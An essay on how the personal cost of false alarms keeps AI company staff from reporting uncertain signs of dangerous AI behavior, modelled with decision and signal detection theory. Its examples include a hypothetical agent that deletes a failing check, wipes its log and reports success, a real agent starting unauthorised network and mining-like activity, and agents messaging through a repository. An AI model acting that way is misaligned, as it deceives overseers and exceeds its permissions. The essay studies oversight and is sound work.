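# How the cost of being wrong keeps AI company staff from warning about dangerous AI behavior

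## False alarms, missed warnings and who pays for them

AI company staff who test systems before public release are often the first to see them behave dangerously. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the people who helped create a model are often the only ones who know enough to identify its risks. These people seldom see proof of danger; they may notice a strange log entry or a test result that does not fit, and it may turn out to be nothing. Anyone who reports such a sign before the facts are clear risks being wrong in front of colleagues. If being wrong would hurt staff more than being right would help them, they will keep some warnings about real dangers to themselves. AI companies publish very little about how often this happens, so any estimate has to rely mostly on decision theory, experiments, and records from hospitals and other workplaces.

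### A hypothetical case

Suppose a researcher at an AI company is checking the work of an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through long tasks by itself. The agent was assigned to fix a faulty program overnight, and its final report lists every check on the program as passed. But the file history shows that one of those checks was removed at 2:14 a.m., and the log of the agent's actions has an eleven-minute gap around that time.

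The missing log entries and the missing check may have an ordinary cause. The logging software drops entries when a disk fills up, which happened twice last month, and a clean-up script sometimes deletes files it should leave alone. But the agent may instead have deleted a check it could not pass, wiped the record and reported success. The researcher puts the chance of this at perhaps one in ten. Finding out would take two colleagues most of a week, and the model is due for release in eight days.

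Developers have faced confusion like that in the invented case. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent model called ROME, describes security alerts about attempts to reach internal network resources and about traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder. They learned only from the model's own logs that the agent had started the activity itself. Investigators may also revise their conclusions later. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) recounts that Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up more than its models for a group of incidents, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation, but some six weeks later judged that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that conclusion.

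The researcher can report or keep quiet, and the agent either deceived its overseers or did not. That makes four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happened | Who gains | Who loses | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | She reports, and the agent did deceive | Future users, the company, and the researcher, who gets some credit | The team, whose release slips | Everyone near the investigation |
| False alarm | She reports in good faith, and it was a logging fault | The company, slightly: it can fix the fault | The researcher, in standing; two colleagues, a week | The same people, and they know who raised it |
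| Miss | She keeps quiet, and the agent did deceive | The team, for a while: it ships on time | Users and outsiders, and perhaps the company later | Possibly nobody, or investigators after some harm |
| Correct silence | She keeps quiet, and it was a logging fault | The team, which keeps its week | Hardly anyone | Nobody |

When a researcher decides not to report a concern, nothing happens that day, whether the concern was real or mistaken. She never learns whether she was prudent or lucky, so she can't correct her judgment for next time. The company can sort the concerns it receives into real and mistaken ones, but it has no record of the concerns it never received. Suppose a manager looks back on a year with one report of a real problem and nineteen false alarms. The staff might be jumpy and report everything, or they might have kept quiet about another five real problems, and the manager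 couldn't tell which from the file.

Someone who warns correctly also gets less credit than one might expect. If the company catches the deceptive agent before release, the harm never occurs, and a sceptical colleague can say that a later test would have caught the agent anyway.

### Two asymmetries

After a false alarm, people remember who asked for the pause and who lost a week of work to it. Usually no particular person is blamed for a missed warning, partly because nobody discovers the miss and partly because so many people could have spoken up. A dozen colleagues may have had access to the log with the gap in it, and two or three may have scrolled past the gap.

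Some evidence suggests that silence is shared in this way. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss, and 26 of those indicated that co-workers also knew of the issue and were uneasy about raising it. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," one of them recalled. The sample is small and drawn from part-time MBA classes, and the figure of 26 rests on what respondents believed about their colleagues. Still, it fits the common experience that no one feels responsible when a whole group stays silent.

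False alarms aren't always easier to trace to one person than missed warnings. If an engineer on night duty has the sole job of answering alerts, a missed warning will be traced to that engineer. An anonymous reporting line can also hide who raised a false alarm.

The two mistakes also harm different people. If the researcher warns and is wrong, she loses some of her colleagues' trust in her judgment, and perhaps a say in the next decision. In a bad case, she might also fear losing her job. Most OpenAI staff work at will, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes, so the company can generally dismiss them without showing cause, and they could lose large future payouts if it did. Dismissal for one honest mistake is presumably rare, but with that much money at stake, even a small chance of it may worry someone. If she keeps quiet and the agent is dangerous, most of the damage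 falls on people she will never meet, such as customers or the owners of systems that the agent later breaks into.

A false alarm also takes a week from the researcher's colleagues and delays the whole company, so no sensible employer would want a full investigation of every oddity. And many researchers care a good deal about the strangers a missed warning could hurt. But the decision is distorted because the researcher feels nearly all the harm from a false alarm and only a fraction of the harm from a missed warning. Her penalty ratio, meaning what she loses by a false alarm divided by what she gains by a correct warning, determines how probable a problem must look before she speaks. That ratio can be far from the one that would be best for everybody.

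### Other reasons for saying nothing

Fear of the consequences of being wrong is only one of many reasons people keep quiet. To help distinguish it from the others, we can ask whether the person would have reported the warning sign if everyone concerned had guaranteed to forgive a mistake.

For the researcher with the gap in her log, the answer is probably yes, because she is unsure of the facts and the guarantee protects her if she turns out to be wrong.

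Bullock and Arnold give a contrasting hypothetical, in which a company's routine safety test reveals that its new model, with a little trickery to get past its refusals, can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee who has read those results has no doubts, but he fears retaliation for being right. A promise to forgive mistakes would not help him, because he has not made one. He needs protection from an employer who would rather keep the results secret.

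Futility is a separate reason for staying silent. A quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed mentioned it, in phrases like "why bother". No guarantee of forgiveness will persuade someone who expects no response to report, but a visible record of managers acting on earlier concerns might.

Some people don't warn because they never recognize the problem. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to agents that were using a software repository as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. When the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with a related outage in early July, the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent" to them, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If that account is right, better monitoring or training might help, but forgiving people for mistaken warnings would not.

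Surveys of workplace silence separate some of these causes, but they seldom isolate the fear of being wrong, which matters most for an uncertain warning. Knoll and colleagues (2021) validated a questionnaire with 8,222 people in 33 countries that separately measures silence from fear, resignation, prosocial motives and selfish motives. Milliken and colleagues found that 30% of their interviewees feared a negative label, 27.5% feared damage to relationships and 22.5% feared punishment, with many people giving more than one reason. The 30% doesn't measure the penalty for being wrong, because the labels people feared were "troublemaker", "tattletale" and "complainer", which are also applied to people who are right. The most common topic of silence in those interviews was the poor performance of a boss or colleague, which the interviewees mostly treated as fact. The closest category to self-doubt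 was a mixed one, in which 32.5% mentioned personal characteristics such as a lack of experience, tenure or rank.

The question about forgiveness also has limits. Suppose the researcher fears looking foolish and believes that nobody would act on her report, and either reason would be enough to keep her quiet. Forgiveness alone would not get her to speak, so the test gives a "no" even though her fear is real. The test measures how much silence forgiveness would end by itself. That is the more useful measure for a company considering such a policy, but it understates how common the fear is. People are also bad at judging what they would have done.

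The guarantee in the question must also cover penalties as small as a raised eyebrow in the next meeting, as well as the threat of dismissal. On paper, companies already forgive staff who turn out to be wrong. All four that answered a question about this in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) said they explicitly protect staff who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation, including demotion, reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager who concludes that the researcher has poor judgment and tells her so at her next review might well be giving honest feedback. *Call on AI Companies* (2025), an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI staff who raise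 concerns, cites one insider at a leading AI company who expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". One person's expectation doesn't show how common such consequences are, but they are the kind of penalty that written rules have the most trouble preventing.

### Where a concern can go

How much a mistaken warning harms a researcher depends heavily on whom they tell. The safest option is to ask a nearby colleague, "Does this gap look odd to you?", because the researcher loses very little if the explanation turns out to be dull. But if the colleague shrugs, the researcher may drop the matter, and perhaps neither of them has the authority to delay a release.

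A manager may have that authority, or know who does. But the manager also writes the researcher's appraisal and decides who gets the interesting projects, so if the researcher is wrong, the person whose opinion of her matters most will see it. OpenAI nevertheless steers AI safety concerns toward ordinary discussion first, saying that people need a lot of context to evaluate them.

OpenAI staff can formally report concerns to the Compliance team or through an "Integrity Line", which takes anonymous reports and lets the company reply to the sender. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an emergency alerting system, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published framework of safety commitments. Someone who files a formal report makes a stronger claim than someone who asks a colleague an informal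 question, and there is a record if the report proves mistaken. Reporting anonymously avoids having one's name attached to a false alarm, but it also means giving up credit for a correct warning. It offers little protection when only three people saw the test run.

OpenAI's policy lets staff take a concern outside the company to a regulator without giving notice, and mentions the California Attorney General's hotline as one option. A researcher who does this puts much more of her reputation at risk, because she implies that her colleagues could not or would not deal with the problem, and a mistaken report may lead to an inquiry into all of them. Her legal protection may also be weakest when her evidence is weak. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger inside the company or to the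 government. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would probably not cover highly speculative fears, or disclosures to the media or watchdog groups.

Staff risk the most when they warn publicly. Strangers judge the claim, people can find it for years, and a retraction rarely reaches as many people as the accusation did.

Most people seem to raise concerns internally first. According to AIWI, three quarters of those who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had first tried to address the problem internally. Awards go only to people whose information proved useful, so the figure doesn't show how people who were mistaken behaved. Reporting internally is not necessarily safe, either. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that it may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal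 reporters made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That share doesn't establish that internal reporting is riskier. If the great majority of people report internally first, the great majority of retaliation cases will start there even if the risk per report is the same on every route.

An employee who is unsure of her facts will probably compromise. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that an agent wiped its log, she may mention it to a colleague but not file a report with Compliance. If the agent did wipe its log and the colleague does nothing, her warning never reaches anyone who could have stopped the release.

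## How much silence a lopsided penalty predicts

The researcher with the gap in her log thinks there is a one in ten chance of a real problem. Using decision theory, we can calculate from her penalty ratio exactly how probable a problem must be before reporting it is better for her than staying silent. If we also estimate how good her evidence is, we can calculate the share of real problems that people in her position will never mention.

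### The reporting threshold

Take silence as the zero point. If she reports and the problem is real, she ends up better off than if she had kept quiet, by an amount G. If she reports and it was only a logging fault, she ends up worse off, by an amount L. Write p for the probability that the problem is real. On average, reporting pays her when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Her penalty ratio, K, is L divided by G. Dividing both sides by G and collecting the terms in p gives

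p > K / (1 + K)

The right-hand side is her reporting threshold, the probability she must assign to a problem before she reports it. If a false alarm hurts her as much as a correct warning helps her, K is 1 and she has to think a real problem more likely than not. At K = 5 she has to be 83% sure, and at K = 1/20 just under 5% is enough. Her one-in-ten suspicion is worth reporting only if K is below 1/9, which means a correct warning must help her more than nine times as much as a false alarm hurts her. That condition is hard to meet because a correct warning often brings so little credit.

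Only the ratio of loss to gain matters, so a company can lower the threshold by reducing the penalty for false alarms or increasing the credit for hits. Suppose an engineer loses 10 points of standing for a false alarm and gains 2 for a hit, which makes K equal to 5. Halving the loss or doubling the gain would bring K down to 2.5. G also includes the blame she avoids by reporting a real problem. If investigators would trace a miss to her one time in four, and she would then lose 32 points, reporting a real problem saves her 8 points on average. Her gain rises from 2 to 10, and K falls from 5 to 1. An engineer alone on night duty should therefore report more readily than one of a dozen people who scrolled past the same log, because a miss is easier to trace to her.

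### From a threshold to a hit rate

The number of real problems that go unreported depends on both the threshold and how often a real problem produces evidence strong enough to push p over it. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, addresses this question. Psychologists use it to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy describes the version needed here, in which an "ideal observer" always picks the response with the higher expected value, and credits the idea to Green and Swets's 1966 work.

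The observer starts from the base rate, b, which here is the share of suspicious signs that come from a real problem. She then looks at the evidence and asks how much more likely it would be if the problem were real than if it were harmless. That figure is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the problem is real equal the starting odds, b/(1 − b), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The condition p > K/(1 + K) is the same as saying that those odds must exceed K, so she should report when

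likelihood ratio > K × (1 − b)/b

β denotes the right-hand side. If 5% of suspicious signs come from real problems, the odds against a real problem are 19 to 1. Someone with K = 1 then needs evidence 19 times as likely to appear when there is a real problem as when the cause is harmless.

To get numbers out of this, suppose that each suspicious sign boils down to one score for the strength of the evidence. Scores for harmless oddities follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for real problems follow a bell curve of the same width with a higher average, d'. This distance, the discriminability, measures how well the evidence separates the two. At a score of y, the likelihood ratio is the height of one curve divided by the height of the other, which works out as exp(d'y − d'²/2). Setting that equal to β and taking logarithms gives the score above which she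 reports:

cutoff = ln(β)/d' + d'/2

The hit rate, meaning the share of real problems that get reported, is the part of the upper curve that lies beyond this cutoff.

Because β is a product, its logarithm is a sum, so the effects of the penalty and the rarity of real problems add together. In Landy's example of airport security, missing a bomb is much worse than searching a harmless suitcase, which lowers the best cutoff, but bombs are very rare, which raises it. A tester looking for deception in an AI model faces the same conflict if she weighs the harm to everyone. If she weighs only her own standing, the payoffs may raise her cutoff too.

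### Two thousand suspicious signs

In this example, d' is 2, so a person who drew the line halfway between the two curves would judge about 84% of signs correctly. Staff come across 2,000 suspicious signs, of which 100 are real problems, a base rate of 5%.

At K = 5, β is 5 × 19 = 95. The natural logarithm of 95 is 4.55, and half of that plus 1 puts the cutoff at 3.28. Real problems average a score of 2, so one of them has to come out 1.28 standard deviations stronger than usual before anyone reports it. About 10% do. A harmless oddity has to reach 3.28 all by itself, and only about one in 1,900 manages that. The same arithmetic for other values of K gives this:

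| Penalty ratio K | How sure the person must be | Cutoff | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 (a miss is 20 times worse) | 5% | 0.97 | 85 | 15 | 313 | 85% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.47 | 32 | 68 | 13 | 32% | 71% |
| 5 | 83% | 3.28 | 10 | 90 | 1 | 10% | 91% |

Most of the fall in the hit rate happens before the penalty looks harsh. The rate drops by 53 percentage points between K = 1/20 and K = 1, and by another 22 between K = 1 and K = 5. At K = 1, a reporter loses exactly as much from a false alarm as she gains from a hit. Many people would call that fair, but staff still keep quiet about two thirds of the real problems.

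Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad for the world as a false alarm, and count each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as 20. If nobody ever reported anything, the total harm would be 2,000 units. With reporting, the total is a little over 600 if staff have K = 1/20, nearly 1,400 if K = 1 and about 1,800 if K = 5. Reporting by staff with K = 5 therefore removes only about a tenth of the harm.

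A manager at that company would still see an excellent record, since 10 of the 11 reports she receives are right, a substantiation rate of 91%. The manager at the company where K is 1/20 receives 398 reports, 313 of them mistaken, and may well complain that staff can't tell serious problems from trivial ones. Yet her staff catch 85 problems, compared with 10 at the first company. People who speak only when they are at least 83% sure will be right more than 83% of the time on average, so a high substantiation rate can be a sign that the company has frightened less certain staff into silence.

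A high substantiation rate can also come from better evidence. If the evidence were much better, with d' = 4, staff with K = 1 would send in about 96 reports and about 90 would be right, giving a substantiation rate of 94% with only 10 misses. The percentage alone can't distinguish this company from the one with 90 misses. The number of confirmed reports is more helpful, because better evidence raises it and a heavier penalty lowers it. If the substantiation rate rises while the number of confirmed reports falls, a manager should worry, unless she has a separate reason to think there are fewer real problems.

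### When the penalty matters little

The penalty affects the cutoff only through ln(K)/d'. Raising the penalty ratio K a hundredfold, from 1/20 to 5, moves the cutoff by 4.6 standard deviations if d' is 1, by 2.3 if d' is 2, and by only 1.2 if d' is 4.

| d' | Base rate | Hit rate at K = 1/20 | Hit rate at K = 1 | Hit rate at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 71% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 58% | 10% | 2% |
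| 2 | 5% | 85% | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 96% | 62% | 31% |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 84% | 58% |
| 3 | 5% | 94% | 70% | 49% |
| 4 | 5% | 98% | 90% | 81% |

When the evidence is nearly conclusive, people report even at a company that punishes mistakes. At K = 5, raising d' from 2 to 4 lifts the hit rate from 10% to 81%, almost as much as cutting the penalty ratio a hundredfold would with the same evidence. For the researcher in the example, a logging system that never dropped entries might encourage reporting as much as a promise not to punish mistakes.

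The penalty also makes little difference when the evidence is very poor, but in this case because staff fail to report almost all dangerous behavior either way. With d' = 1 and a base rate of 5%, lowering K from 5 to 1 would raise a company's hit rate from almost zero to only 0.7%. Its managers might reasonably conclude that fear was never the problem, but they would have stopped too early, since at K = 1/20 the hit rate is 71%.

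A mistaken belief about the base rate can silence people about as much as fear of the penalty does. Someone with K = 5 who knows that 5% of signs are real has a β of 95. Someone with K = 1 who wrongly thinks that only 1% are real has a β of 99. Each reports about one real problem in ten, but only the first is holding back because of the penalty. Such errors are probably common. Landy, citing an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues, notes that people are bad at choosing a cutoff when what they are looking for is very rare or very common. For a new kind of AI behavior, there may be no past record from which to estimate a base rate.

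### When management decides who was right

So far, whether the reporter gains or loses has depended on the facts. In a workplace, somebody has to judge the report, and that person can get it wrong or prefer not to look. In *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, Ercole (2026) models this for the UK's National Health Service, where bodies called trusts run the hospitals. A staff member sees a violation and decides whether to report it. Colleagues then decide whether to back the report, and the trust's management decides whether to validate it.

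Reporting costs the member of staff an amount c in any case. If management validates the report she receives a benefit B, and if management declines it she suffers a punishment P. Let π be the probability that management validates. Reporting then beats silence when

π(B − c) − (1 − π)(P + c) > 0

When the brackets are multiplied out, the terms in πc cancel, which leaves π(B + P) > P + c. So she reports only if

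π > (P + c) / (B + P)

This has the same form as the earlier threshold. The reporter's loss is P + c and her gain is B − c, and putting those into K/(1 + K) gives the same fraction. The left-hand side is now the probability that management will agree, rather than the probability that the problem is real. If management rejects her report, she is penalised even if she was right. Ercole mentions the Countess of Chester Hospital, where consultants warned about a high death rate among newborn babies. Executives sent them into mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing.

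Some made-up numbers show the difference between silence from fear and silence from futility. Let B be 10, P be 4 and c be 1. The reporter then needs a 36% chance of validation. If the trust abolished the punishment, she would need only 10%, because reporting would still take time and effort. Someone who gives her report a 20% chance therefore keeps quiet out of fear, while someone who gives it a 5% chance would keep quiet even without the punishment.

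Ercole treats every reporter as either genuine or vexatious, so none is honestly mistaken. Including reporters who are unsure whether they are right increases the predicted silence. Suppose management never validates a false alarm and validates only half of the reports about real problems. A reporter then has to think a problem is 71% likely to be real before her chance of validation reaches the 36% she needs to speak up. If management validates fewer than 36% of reports about real problems, she keeps quiet even when she is certain.

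Her colleagues could improve her odds by backing her, and much of Ercole's paper explains why they don't. A colleague who supports a report that management validates gets some credit, and more credit the more serious the problem is. But supporting a report takes effort, and giving evidence exposes the colleague's own conduct to investigation. Ercole calls this "collective implication", and the risk is greatest when the whole team has been living with the problem. If management declines the report, the colleague who backed it has spent effort and lost reputation for no credit. Staying silent in that case may even win management's approval, though a later inquiry could identify the silent colleague as a bystander.

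Each colleague has a private impression of how severe the problem is, and offers support only if it exceeds

[k + I + D × s/(1 − s)] / v

Here k is the effort, I is the cost of exposing one's own conduct, v is the credit earned per unit of severity, D is how much better off a colleague is for having kept quiet when management declines, and s is the share of colleagues whose support management needs before it will validate. A colleague right at the cutoff doesn't know how many others will join in, so they treat every level of support as equally likely and put the chance of validation at 1 − s. D counts once if management needs half the team but four times if it needs 80%, and the problem then has to look far more serious before anyone will speak up.

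That expression does not include the punishment P, because only the reporter bears it. Laws that protect her job therefore make her colleagues no more willing to confirm her account, and management has as little support for it as before. Ercole writes that "reports increase while validations do not," and argues that this is why thirty years of British reform have disappointed.

Taken literally, that is slightly too strong. Ercole assumes that c is always above zero, and by the paper's own condition nobody who knows that management will reject her report would make one, however well the law protected her job. Protection can bring in more reports only if some chance of validation remains or reporters overrate that chance. In the numerical example, abolishing the punishment brings in people whose chance of validation is between 10% and 36%. Management will reject most of their reports, so the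 share it validates falls. But it will validate some, and the trust would otherwise have missed those problems.

Rejected reports may also make later ones less likely to be accepted. When a manager leaves, the successor inherits a file that records a concern as "unsubstantiated" without recording whether anybody investigated it. The successor may reasonably take the entry as a sign that staff at this trust raise poor concerns. Suppose that 80% of reports are genuine at a trust with a good reporting culture and 40% at one with a bad culture, and that managers believe half of all reports are properly investigated. Each unsubstantiated entry then multiplies the odds of a good culture by 0.75. After five entries, even if nobody investigated any of them, a manager who started at even odds puts the chance of a good culture at 19% and expects 48% of new reports to be genuine instead of 60%.

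Ercole did not estimate any of these quantities from data, and says that no usable data exist. The model shows that the pattern could arise from people acting sensibly in their own interest, but not how much of the silence in real hospitals arises this way. Management's reluctance may also reflect the burden of investigating every report.

*Snitches Get Stitches* (Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar dependence on other people when someone leaks documents to a journalist. The whistleblower in its game does best if the journalist trusts her, the public takes the journalist's side and a regulator is strong enough to protect her. If each of these has an independent, even chance of happening, she gets all three one time in eight. This game has no branch in which she is honestly mistaken, either, so everything that can go wrong for her depends on how others respond.

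### Protecting a reputation for good judgment

People may keep quiet because they want to seem competent, even if nobody sets out to punish them. Economists have studied this for decades with investors and advisers in mind.

In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert who reports to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the truth and judges the expert's ability by whether she was right. In the simplest version, the world has two possible states and neither person knows the expert's ability. If t is the average ability, on a scale from 0 to 1, an expert reads the evidence correctly with probability (1 + t)/2. They show that she reports truthfully only if the base rate is between (1 − t)/2 and (1 + t)/2. When the average expert is right 80% of the time, t is 0.6, so the base rate must be between 20% and 80%.

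A base rate of 5% is well outside that range. After an alarming reading, the chance of a real problem is still only 17%, so an expert who wants to look accurate will call the sign harmless and expect to be right 83% of the time. The evaluator can work this out too, and so learns nothing from her all-clear. Her penalty ratio is exactly 1, because being right about a harmless sign helps her reputation as much as being right about a dangerous one. So even a company that followed up every sign and scored its staff purely on accuracy would miss 68 of the 100 real problems in the earlier example. Fox and Van Weelden (2012) similarly conclude in *Costly transparency* that if an evaluator sees how things turned out, a career-minded expert may lean further toward whatever is most likely, which can leave the evaluator worse off when one mistake is much more harmful than the other.

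*Reputational cheap talk* assumes that the evaluator always learns the truth, whatever the expert said. AI companies can't learn the truth about concerns nobody raised, so an employee who stays silent keeps the reputation she had. Suppose half of all experts are good and are right 90% of the time, while the other half are right 70% of the time. A correct warning raises the chance that she is a good expert only from 50% to 56%, because colleagues expected her to be right anyway. A false alarm lowers it to 25%. She can lose 25 points or gain about 6, so K is 4 and she needs to be 80% sure before she warns. In the earlier example, that means a hit rate of about 12%. This happens even though her colleagues aren't vindictive and correctly update their opinion of her on the cases they see.

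When evidence comes in degrees, experts also shade their reports toward what everyone already expects, because evaluators tend to treat extreme readings as noise. Experts who know they are good do this less. *Professional Advice*, an earlier working paper by Ottaviani and Sørensen, shows that an expert judged this way can credibly convey which way her evidence points but not how strongly. The researcher with the missing log entries therefore can't credibly convey a message like "probably nothing, but one chance in ten that it's serious."

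Warning is harder still when colleagues have already spoken. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their standing in the labor market may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own good information. In their model, smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, so a manager who disagrees with the previous one casts doubt on both. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, found that the copying hardly depends on this assumption. Suppose 40% of warning signs point to a real problem, and two testers each read the evidence correctly 80% of the time. The first finds nothing alarming and says so, which lowers the chance of a problem to 14%. The second then gets an alarming reading, which cancels out the first and brings the chance back to 40%. That is a grave risk, but it is below one half, so a tester who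 wants to be right will agree that there is no problem.

### How far the assumptions hold

These predictions assume that people calculate correctly and care about the things in the formula. Experiments have to settle whether they do. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the true state was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but also behaved in ways it doesn't predict.

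The formula assumes that the reporter knows what she stands to gain and lose. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that signal detection research has typically ignored uncertainty about payoffs, while economists have studied it and ignored uncertainty about the evidence. A reporter faces both. Even if she considers only average outcomes, a small chance of a large loss matters. Suppose she loses 10 points of standing for a false alarm and gains 10 for a hit. If a false alarm also carries a 1% risk of losing a payout worth 1,000 points, her expected loss from it rises to 20 and K doubles from 1 to 2. People generally weigh losses more heavily than gains, and feeling them twice as keenly would have the same effect. Either change alone cuts the hit rate in the main example from 32% to 21%. People also tend to overweight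 small probabilities, which could encourage a report if she overweights a one-in-ten danger, or discourage it if she overweights the chance of dismissal. On balance, the formula probably predicts too little silence when payoffs are uncertain.

Assuming a single observer can make the predicted chance of a report too low or too high. If twelve people at K = 5 each had separate evidence about the same problem and decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would report it is about 72%, compared with 10% for one person. But if all twelve are looking at the same ambiguous log and it leaves one of them unconvinced, it may well leave all of them unconvinced. They may also rely on each other. If someone else would have reported a real problem half the time anyway, each person's own report achieves half as much. K then rises from 5 to 10, and each person's chance of reporting a real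 problem falls to 5%.

People can also talk to each other or look for more evidence before they decide, and in those cases the formula predicts too much silence. Two independent readings of equal quality raise d' from 2 to 2.8, which at K = 5 increases the hit rate from 10% to 42%. This is a good reason to ask a colleague who has access to different records, if there is time before the release.

The assumption most likely to exaggerate the silence is that reporters think only of themselves. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) assumes that advisers are concerned with seeming well informed "rather than with the decisions made on the basis of their recommendations". That may be fair to some stock analysts, but it seems less fair to someone who took a job looking for dangerous behavior in AI systems. Even a little concern for strangers greatly reduces the predicted silence.

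The researcher in the earlier example loses 10 points of standing for a false alarm and gains 2 for a hit. Suppose a hit is worth 1,000 points to everyone else and a false alarm loses them 50. If she gives their interests one hundredth of the weight she gives her own, her loss becomes 10.5 and her gain becomes 12, so K falls from 5 to about 0.9 and her hit rate rises from 10% to 34%. If she gives their interests one tenth of the weight, K is about 0.15 and her hit rate is 69%.

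Her concern for others leads her to speak only if she thinks speaking will help them. If she believes managers act on only one in five reports of real problems, she counts the benefit to strangers at a fifth of its full size. Even with the weight at one tenth, K then rises back to about 0.7 and her hit rate drops from 69% to 39%.

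## Experiments on speaking up when one may be wrong

The calculations above assume that people move their reporting threshold exactly as far as the rewards and penalties justify. In laboratory tests, people mostly move it in the right direction but tend to move it much too little.

### Paying people to be wrong more often

Psychologists at the University of Texas tested this with tasks unrelated to whistleblowing. In one, eight people each spent sixteen sessions of about an hour diagnosing imaginary patients. The height of a bar on a screen represented the result of a medical test, and the player had to say which of two invented diseases the patient had. The diseases were equally common and their test results overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. In the basic version, a correct diagnosis of the first disease earned three points, a correct diagnosis of the second earned one, and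 a wrong answer earned nothing. The points determined the players' pay.

Naming the second disease is like reporting a concern. Compared with naming the first, it earns a player one point more if it is correct and three points fewer if it is wrong. K is therefore 3, and a player who cared only about points would need to be at least 75% sure to name the second disease.

When the test results separated the diseases poorly (d' = 1), the players moved their cutoff, on average, less than a fifth of the way from the neutral point to the point that earned the most. With better evidence (d' = 2.2), they moved it about halfway. Psychologists call this conservative cutoff placement, where "conservative" means close to the neutral point, not cautious.

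In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, eight players sorted dots into two categories by their position on a screen. The experimenters sometimes paid three cents for one category and one cent for the other, and sometimes made one category three times as common as the other. Both changes should have shifted the players' cutoff between the categories by the same amount. When the evidence was poor, the median player made about a third of the right adjustment for the payoffs and about 80% of the right adjustment for the base rate. Players varied a lot, with one overshooting the best cutoff for the payoffs and another moving the wrong way.

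Players stop short of the best cutoff partly because earnings barely change near it, so they get little feedback that moving closer would earn them more. But players also seem to like being right. In the poor-evidence task, an ideal player would be right 69% of the time with the neutral cutoff, but only 61% of the time with the cutoff that earned the most money. Players don't face this trade-off when one category is simply more common, because the same cutoff then earns the most money and gives the most correct answers.

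The experimenters tested this idea in the diagnosis game by changing the feedback. Normally, after each answer, players saw what a correct diagnosis would have earned. In the other version, they saw what an ideal player, who was often wrong too, would have earned. When the evidence was poor, this feedback moved the average player's cutoff nearly halfway to the best one. Players did somewhat worse in the harder task when a wrong answer lost a point instead of earning nothing, even though the experimenters had adjusted the other payoffs to keep the best cutoff the same.

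These players gave up money to be right more often, even though no colleague was judging them. A company that wants its staff to report anything with at least a 5% chance of being real is asking them to be wrong about four times out of five. Some people will dislike being wrong that often even if nobody holds a false alarm against them.

When people adjust their cutoff too little, penalties also do less harm than the formula implies, and removing them helps less. In the earlier example of 2,000 suspicious signs, staff might allow fully for the rarity of real problems but shift their cutoff only half as far as the penalty ratio warrants. They would then report 19% of real problems at K = 5, instead of 10%, and 61% at K = 1/20, instead of 85%. Lowering K from 5 to 1/20 would still triple the hit rate, but the gain would be 42 percentage points rather than the 75 the formula predicts.

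### The smoke-filled room

A person doing a diagnosis task alone doesn't risk embarrassment in front of others. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had people fill in questionnaires in a waiting room, then let smoke in through a wall vent. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who glanced at it and went back to their forms.

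In a third version, three real participants sat together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. Someone did in only three of the eight groups. Across all eight groups, one of the 24 participants reported the smoke within the first four minutes.

Writers on AI risk have used the scene to illustrate people who see signs of danger and do nothing because nobody wants to be the one who panics. On this reading, the gap between 75% and 10% comes from a penalty for false alarms, since whoever runs for help will look silly if the smoke turns out to be steam.

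The participants who stayed put said instead that they had decided it wasn't a fire. They took it for steam, air-conditioning vapor or smog, and two people from different groups suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. They also said they had paid little attention to the others in the room, which is hard to believe given the results. People may not notice or admit their own embarrassment, so these interviews don't rule it out.

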